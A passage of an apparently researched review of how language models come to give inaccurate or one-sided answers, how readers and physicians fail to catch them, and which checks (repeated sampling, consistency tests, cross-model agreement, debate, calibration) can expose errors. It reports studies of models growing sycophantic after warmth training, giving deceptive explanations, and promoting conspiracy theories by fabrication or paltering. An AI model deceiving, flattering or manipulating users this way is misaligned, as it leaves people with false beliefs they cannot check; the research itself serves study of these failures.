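Developers also train models for qualities other than accuracy, such as friendliness. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations with chatbots and had the replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs and compared the retrained models with the originals on questions with known answers.

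The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.2 on a test about conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. When the user also stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was also wider when the user expressed sadness.

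The researchers also trained two models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone did not cause the errors. The warm models gave shorter answers, but this explained little of the increase in errors. Instructing two of the models to be warm had a similar effect, but it was smaller and less consistent. The experiment also shows that sycophancy can increase without any reward for agreement, since the models only imitated the rewritten replies. People often soften hard truths to spare someone's feelings, and a model that learns a warm style may also learn this habit.

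Common tests of general ability would not have revealed the problem. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on the knowledge test.

Training models to be persuasive can also make them less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions up to 27%. These methods worked largely by getting the models to use more information. Where they increased persuasion, they also systematically reduced accuracy. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, since a model that makes many claims quickly may just make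 more mistakes. But a model arguing for one side will presumably make most of its mistakes in that side's favor.

### A political lean after training for truth

If rewarding approval, warmth or persuasion makes models less accurate, developers could reward truth directly. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that this may have a political side effect. They trained reward models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four collections of facts: TruthfulQA, science questions, statements based on Wikipedia, and simple facts that other language models had written. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic.

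Left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection. The gap usually grew with model size. Publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also scored left-leaning statements higher.

The lean could come from political claims in the training data, which could have taught the reward models a political preference directly. Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other collections. They removed it before training, and the lean still appeared. The lean could also come from the political statements. GPT-3.5 wrote all of them, and it may have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual.

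The reward models may instead have learned to score statements by their style. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a model could score both lower for that word. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that uses only three words at a time. It leaned the same way as the full models on the facts written by language models, so style may explain the result there, but it showed no such pattern on the other three collections. However, a three-word model cannot detect broader features of style, such as the measured tone of an encyclopedia.

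A third explanation is that left-leaning statements agree with the facts more often, at least on some topics. If so, the lean should be strongest where the facts are most settled. In the study's regression for reward models trained for truthfulness, right-leaning statements scored lower than left-leaning ones by about 0.07 on climate change and 0.23 on labor unions, but higher by 0.15 on the death penalty. The human causes of climate change are much better established than any fact that would settle whether unions are good, so this explanation doesn't fit the results well.

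Fulay and colleagues do not identify the cause of the lean. Their experiment also lacks a comparison from before training, because a model without reward training produces no reward scores. Some of the lean may therefore come from associations the models learned in pretraining. A higher score for a pro-union statement is also not necessarily an epistemic bias, since many such statements express values. The result is still a warning that a model trained on plain facts can have a preference on questions those facts don't answer.

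### Leans that tests of facts can miss

Alber and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* that models trained on data containing medical falsehoods were more likely than uncorrupted models to make harmful medical errors, yet scored as well on standard medical benchmarks.

A model can also learn to respond in a one-sided way when it does not know the facts. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) studied how models take on the attitudes of online communities, including Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers. When news is uncertain, the Russian bloggers more often dispute a report or propose another cause, while the Ukrainian bloggers more often suspend judgment or demand evidence.

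The researchers made models imitate each community by instructing them to or by training them on its posts from before a particular event. They then suppressed the models' knowledge of the event by weakening the internal components most closely tied to it, and checked that the models could no longer recall it. One event was the killing of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha in 2022. The prompts mentioned only Western media reports of alleged crimes by Russian troops in a Ukrainian town, without naming Bucha.

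Each model's mix of responses still stayed close to that of the community it imitated, which suggests that the models had not just memorized what each community said about Bucha. The researchers scored the difference between mixes from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Models without this preparation, and models that imitated the opposing community, averaged between 0.30 and 0.44, well above the models that imitated the right one.

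The models that imitated a community also responded more consistently than the controls. Gerard and colleagues generated five responses to each prompt and calculated their entropy, a measure of variety that is zero when all five are of the same kind and about 0.72 bits when four are of one kind and one is of another. Entropy stayed below 0.7 bits for the imitating models and exceeded 1.2 bits for the controls. The researchers could not guarantee that they had removed every trace of the event, but traces of one event would not easily explain results that held across several events.

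They classified responses by kind and did not score accuracy. But a model that tends to dispute reports embarrassing to one side will be wrong in that side's favor whenever such reports are true. Questions about well-documented events may not expose this habit, because the model is not uncertain about answers it learned in training. An auditor would have to give the model incomplete reports of unfamiliar events, equally embarrassing to each side, and compare how often it disputes the reports about each.

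## Experiments on whether people notice

A one-sided answer does little harm to a reader who notices the bias. To find out how often people notice, researchers show them model outputs without telling them which are accurate, then record which ones they believe.

The truth-tracking score, J, applies to readers as well as models. A reader's J is the chance of accepting a correct answer minus the chance of accepting a wrong one. Someone who accepts 90% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones has a J of 0.05, and that person's beliefs will take on almost any lean in the answers.

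### What readers go by

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge an answer by how it sounds when they can't check it. They had GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o answer exam or trivia questions and explain their answers. Each of 301 paid participants read 40 explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw, from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

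They compared the models' internal confidence with participants' confidence ratings by measuring how often each was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time, but participants' ratings were higher only 59–60% of the time. So the models' probabilities held a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, and very little of it reached the readers. Participants also overestimated the models on the exam questions. The two models that answered them were right only about half the time, on questions the researchers had picked to span a wide range of model confidence.

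In a second experiment, the explanations varied in stated confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") and came in three lengths. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, from a bare statement of about nine words to explanations with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They were more confident in the right answer than in a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none.

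Participants also answered the exam questions after reading the model's answer, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so it was sensible for them to defer to the model, even though that meant adopting all of its mistakes.

Readers respond to expressions of doubt, so it matters whether models use them where doubt is warranted. *Saying More Than They Know* compares 75 argumentative texts by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It distinguishes wording that ties a claim to its evidence, such as "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which only sounds uncertain. The models' texts had about twice as much performed hesitancy per sentence as either group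 of human texts. About 24% of the models' texts ended by leaving the question open, compared with 3% of the experts' texts and 8% of the other human texts. If models write "this remains an open question" out of habit, the phrase no longer helps readers tell which questions are open.

The paper also combines rhetoric and hesitancy in a single score:

divergence = (rhetorical devices per sentence × performed hesitancy per sentence) ÷ (1 + evidence markers per sentence)

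The models' texts averaged 0.017 and the experts' 0.009. The score is a poor measure of plain overconfidence, because a text full of bold claims scores zero if it contains no performed hesitancy. The study also did not measure the texts' accuracy or readers' reactions, and it used a language model to find the markers without fully checking the results against human coders.

### Medical answers of low accuracy

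Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the model's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then ran three experiments with 100 people each. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or a program had written each answer, and they were right about half the time. In the second, participants rated answers without knowing the source:

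| Source of the answer | Share rated valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Willingness to follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Model, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

If rating an answer valid counts as accepting it, the participants' J for the model's answers was 0.95 − 0.87, or 0.08. The differences between the low-accuracy answers and the doctors' answers were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer bad advice from a model to advice from a doctor. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may have lowered the ratings those answers received.

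The "low accuracy" label covers answers that most of the physicians rated "maybe" as well as ones they rejected outright. These physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to rate answers without knowing the source, those physicians rated the model's answers about as accurate as the doctors'. Physicians who knew the source rated the model's answers much lower. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been more accurate than the label implies, in which case participants were somewhat more discerning than a J of 0.08 suggests.

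### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without verifying it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* traces this definition to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which attributed the tendency to how people divide their attention. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, uses a stricter definition: accepting automated advice while disregarding information that contradicts it. Experiments with doctors are a better test of automation bias in this stricter sense, because doctors often have such information, while laypeople reading exam answers usually don't.

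*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
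|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers simulated the AI product, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to a machine, not how often a real product misleads them.

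*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20).

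Only half the cases contained an error. If the two groups did equally well on the error-free cases, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. This happened even though physicians could choose whether to consult the model. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The comparison group got error-free advice instead of no advice, so the trial measures the effect of the errors but can't show whether physicians would do better without a model.

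The errors in that trial had no common direction. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which an AI system gave clinicians systematically biased recommendations. The recommendations also lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Doctors can also underuse good advice. *AI Consilium* also describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly alone. A reader's J falls both when they reject right answers and when they accept wrong ones, so general suspicion of models does not solve the problem of automation bias.

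One study of routine care found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which the paper calls compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. That conclusion seems too strong. The researchers planted no errors, and if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, the notes would look the same whether or not doctors adopted its suggestions.

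### Explanations for false claims

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing to readers, even though it gives them something to examine. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw feedback from an AI system and could change their rating. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason that GPT-3 had written.

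Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points on false headlines and 0.40 on true ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that the deceptive ones may have been more novel or emotional. Participants may also have had more room to move toward error than toward the truth. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one.

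Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people resist a tempting first answer, were not significantly more resistant to wrong feedback on headlines. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation, though some of them may have known less than they thought.

Deceptive explanations produced 0.35 points less belief in false headlines when they were logically invalid than when they were valid. An explanation is logically invalid if it could be true without making the label true, as in "The mayor has resigned, because voters disliked her." Readers can check for this without knowing any facts, but the check does not detect a valid argument with a false premise.

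The study's answer key may also contain a mistake. One published example marks the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. The results above come from the headlines, so an error among the trivia items would not affect them.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Most of these experiments planted individual errors. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whole conversations that leaned one way. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

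The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

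In the first two experiments, the model was about equally persuasive whether it argued for or against a theory, although it made far more false claims when arguing for one. Arguing for the truth did produce large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

Participants did not notice that one model was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.11 and 3.84 out of 5) and said that it gave them more new information (6.15 and 5.14 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative, perhaps because it was supporting an idea they already found plausible. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but it rose more after the misleading one. When they rated bias from −2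 to 2, the averages for the two models were 0.14 and 0.19, a difference that was not significant. Both averages are close to the middle of the scale, even though each model was arguing for one side on instruction. (The paper also reports a composite rating, pooled over all four experiments, that slightly favors the debunking model. This doesn't fit its other statements about the ratings.)

The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 23.2, 20.9 and 16.1 points when promoting a theory, and 41%, 82% and 89% of their claims, respectively, were false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite being told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points, so developers can apparently build a model that resists being used this way.

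The researchers instructed these models to mislead people, so the experiments don't show how strongly an ordinary assistant's unintended lean would affect anyone. But the participants were much like users who cannot check, because they had no firm view of their own and couldn't verify the model's claims during the conversation.

### Misleading people with accurate claims

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model made no real attempt to promote the theory and often argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model kept 64% of the persuasive effect it had without the instruction.

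To explain how the model persuaded people without lying, Costello and colleagues point to paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A model promoting the theory that aircraft spray mind-altering chemicals could, for example, describe real cloud-seeding programs without mentioning that they have nothing to do with the trails behind airliners. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments.

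This is experimental evidence that omission and emphasis can mislead people, as the first section described. Checking answers one claim at a time can miss this, because a fact-checker might find nothing to correct in a conversation that still leaves the reader with a false belief.

### Sources, warnings and other aids

Developers often add links to sources so that readers can check an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of checking with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that retrieves medical texts and cites them. The physicians judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers.

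Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The averages conceal a large difference between cases in which the physician thought a source supported CORA and cases in which they didn't:

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
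| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had good reason to give weight to the sources. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supportive source, and 66% of the time otherwise. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians who had the right answer usually gave it up.

The bottom row of the table covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The researchers also didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. If so, the sources caused less of the difference than it appears.

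Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested these aids only in combination, so it can't show which of them worked. The ratings averaged the judgments of three other language models, so a misconception shared by all three could turn the light green for a wrong answer.

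A model could also convey its own doubts better. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings in which the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. No participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the size of the benefit in practice is uncertain.

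Familiarity with AI may make people somewhat harder to persuade. Across the four conspiracy-theory experiments, participants who used AI more frequently changed their beliefs less, by about 4 points for each standard deviation of use. Greater trust in AI went with larger changes, of about 5 points. The experiments did not assign participants to use AI more or less, so frequent users may have been harder to persuade for other reasons.

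Corrections worked well after the first conspiracy-theory experiment. The researchers told participants in the promoting group that the model had misled them, and the participants then had a second conversation in which the model rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction required someone who knew which claims were false, and a user with an unchecked answer has nobody to tell them.

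People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would post in favor of the theory by 24 percentage points, but when promoting the theory, none of the four models raised that share by more than 9 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when they might spread something false, which would mean they are capable of more caution than they apply to their private beliefs.

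### How far the experiments reach

Participants in these studies had less opportunity and less reason to check answers than many users do. Steyvers and colleagues told people not to look up the trivia answers, and Shekar and colleagues asked people to imagine being the patient. Someone with a real symptom might search further or ask a doctor. Most laypeople in the studies were paid online volunteers, and the trials with physicians were small.

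The experiments also used far more errors than users of a good assistant would normally see. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the two trials with planted errors, and about half of the feedback was wrong in the headline study. Frequent errors could make participants more suspicious than ordinary users, in which case the studies underestimate how often people miss a mistake. But some participants may have assumed that researchers would not show them bad advice, which would have the opposite effect.

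Many of the models in these experiments are old. Shekar et al. and Danry et al. used GPT-3, and most of the answers in Steyvers et al. came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Newer models make fewer factual mistakes, but the fourth conspiracy-theory experiment, which used models from 2025 and 2026, provides no evidence that people have become better at catching them.

Apart from the ratings of bias in the conspiracy-theory experiments, these studies measure whether people detect a wrong answer, which is easier than detecting a lean. Suppose a reader sees 40 answers from a model that is wrong 10% of the time and, unlike any participant in these studies, catches all four errors. If all four are false denials, the reader might suspect a lean but would need many more answers to be confident, because a model equally likely to err in either direction would make all four errors in the same direction one time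 in eight (2 × ½⁴).

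## Checks that need no known answer

Most participants in those experiments saw only one answer. Without knowing the correct answer, a researcher can ask a model the same question many times, reword it, ask other models, or look inside the model's network. Outputs alone cannot establish accuracy, so each method depends on some further assumption. That assumption is usually more reliable when errors are random than when the model leans the same way every time.

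### Asking again

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, uses this to find suspect claims by comparing an answer with others the model gives to the same prompt. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a related tool, counts how often each word or a close synonym appears across the answers. If "Lisbon" appears in nineteen answers and "Porto" in one, the answer with "Porto" looks doubtful.

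Counting words works badly when a model expresses one idea in several ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure variation in meaning. The method sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing and calculates

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with ten different birthdays have an entropy of about 3.3 bits. If seven answers give one date and three give another, the entropy is about 0.9 bits, and if all ten agree, it is zero.

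A model that has learned a myth can also give consistent answers. If it always answers that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the entropy of its answers is zero, just as it would be for a fact it has learned well. Farquhar and colleagues' method targets "confabulations", which they define as arbitrary and incorrect answers and describe as only a subset of hallucinations. They don't claim that it catches consistent errors like this one.

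Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers that a model gives consistently. They asked models trivia and science questions, took each model's main answer and drew 15 more. They called a wrong answer "self-consistent" if all 15 meant the same thing. They then measured how often semantic entropy rated a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Across four models, it did so 82–92% of the time for errors that varied between samples, but only 36–54% of the time for self-consistent errors. The rate can fall below 50% because self-consistent errors by definition don't vary, while right answers sometimes vary a little.

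Larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If that pattern continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three OpenAI models, with 50 answers to each question. Higher agreement was weakly associated with higher accuracy in every comparison. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of a set of graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was this consistent on fewer questions, and 36% of its consistent answers were wrong.

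These are 2025 models that were not trained to reason at length before answering, and Ding suspects that the answer key is wrong for a few questions, so we can infer little about current assistants from the error rates. But on 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, even though each had written their own prompt.

Some of this agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same on only 35% of them. Both models Ding tested this way also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Reordering the options once or twice can reveal this effect, while repeating the original question 50 times would not.

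Agreement on a wrong answer can also arise by chance rather than from a misconception, because any batch of guesses has a most common answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that chance explained essentially all the wrong agreement in the freely downloadable models it tested, but left some unexplained in the GPT-4.1 family.

### Looking for contradictions

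*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) introduces a general method for testing models. The tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then looks for model answers that break that relation. In the paper's example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup must, to be consistent, give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win without doing so. A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one.

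The researchers tested forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against four rules. The table gives the share of cases in which a model broke a rule by a wide margin.

| Rule | What it requires | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Different wordings of a question get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
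| Monotonicity | The predicted 100-metre world record never gets slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

A model is least likely to satisfy the last rule by accident. If it gives A a 50% chance, B a 40% chance, and A a 60% chance if B happens, the rule requires it to give B a 48% chance if A happens.

Newer language models probably break these rules less often, but even very strong systems can fail such tests. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who should win, and the program usually rated both versions about equally. But in rare cases, rotating or mirroring a position changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69%. A search designed to provoke contradictions found up to nine times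 as many large ones as random testing did.

Passing these tests proves much less than failing them because, as Fluri and colleagues warn, a model can still have faults when the tests find no violations. Improving a model's results on one test also may not help on others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

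Checking for contradictions can expose a lean, depending on its cause. Model B, from the first section, missed 100 of the 500 clinics that open on Saturdays. Suppose a user also asks it whether each clinic is *closed* on Saturdays. If the model favors the word "no", it will say that some clinics are neither open nor closed, and the user will know something is wrong. But if it has learned from its training text that clinics rarely open at weekends, it will answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second for the clinics it missed, and these answers will be consistent even though both are wrong.

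A model that gives the town's bus line an 80% chance of paying for itself and a 20% chance of failing to do so satisfies the negation rule, even if it overestimates the chances of every bus line.

### Asking other models

A second model can expose a mistake that the first makes every time, provided the second doesn't make it too. As the calculation about shared misconceptions showed, a user can't easily tell from the answers how many errors the models share, but researchers with answer keys can measure this.

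Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because exam writers choose wrong options that look tempting.

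Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but using models from different companies did not eliminate shared errors. More accurate models had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

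Tan and colleagues are more optimistic about second models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, which cover only questions that both models get wrong. If a second model is wrong on 20% of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it repeats 12% of the first model's errors. It could help a user catch the other 88%, but the user would have no warning about the 12%.

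Shared errors create a lean if they go the same way, and *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) is direct evidence that they can. Three models sorted 100 examples from mathematics tutoring conversations by what had gone wrong for the student. The paper measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Kappa was 0.76–0.78 between the models but only 0.52–0.60 between the models and labels that human raters had settled on together, and the models' errors tended toward the same categories. The human labels may contain mistakes too, because the raters had agreed with each other less than the models did before the raters discussed their differences.

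*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company. Mixing leading commercial models with freely downloadable ones gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes. The paper also proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges with similar errors, but it uses a small set of trusted labels to decide when to do this.

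Using a single model as a judge has a more predictable effect. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

Agreement can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between different models can select correct solutions better than a process reward model, which is trained to grade each step of a solution. The benefit depends on how independent the models' errors are, because models with independent errors are less likely to agree on a wrong answer. But the paper also describes a "shared-error floor", the share of problems on which every model gives the same wrong answer. If the floor on some subject is 4%, even the strictest agreement rule cannot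 remove those errors.

### Debate and counter-evidence

In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. This assumes that a false answer is harder to defend against an informed opponent than a true one. The judge doesn't need to know the answer but must be able to tell a sound rebuttal from an empty one.

The conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues offer some evidence both for and against debate. The corrections afterward worked, so exposing an error can help someone who could not have found it alone. But GPT-4o was about as persuasive arguing for a conspiracy theory as against it, and a judge would do no better than chance if debaters were equally persuasive on both sides. Neither result comes from a real debate, in which each speaker can answer the other.

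Debate also depends on having at least one side that can identify what is wrong with the false answer. A model told to disagree may have no useful objection if it shares its opponent's misconception. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested something close to this, using medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three standard tests, 13–22% of these unanimous answers were wrong, and on a much harder test, 79% were. Instructing the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous votes.

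Documents that contained counter-evidence overturned 14.0–26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. The difference is useful but leaves most errors in place. Suppose 150 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and counter-evidence overturns 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. A user who discards every overturned answer throws out 30 wrong answers and 34 right ones. Of the 936 that remain, 120 are wrong, so the error rate falls only from 15% to 12.8%.

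Because the documents brought in information from outside the model, this method is closer to an independent check than the others described so far. It will fail where the documents repeat the model's mistake or where nobody has written down the counter-evidence.

Letting models talk until they agree, without a judge, is riskier. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some groups of small models confidently agreed on false claims, and that which models talked to each other had little effect on the group's conclusion. The paper suggests first testing pairs of models on claims known to be false, to see whether talking moves them toward believing those claims. That test requires known answers, and larger models may behave differently.

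### Stated confidence

A user can also ask a model how sure it is. The reply is useful only if the model is well calibrated, with confidence that matches its accuracy. Here are two imaginary models that each answer 1,000 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers, well-calibrated model | Right answers, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 110 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 195 |
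| 95% | 500 | 475 | 400 |

The second model is right on 55%, 65% and 80% of the answers in the three rows. Its stated confidence is too high by 5, 15 and 15 percentage points. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row, is 13 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

The first two columns would look the same to a user of either model. Researchers need an answer key to fill in the others. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, also say that stated confidence can be validated only against an independent criterion of correctness. Researchers can do this on questions with known answers, but the result may not carry over to other questions.

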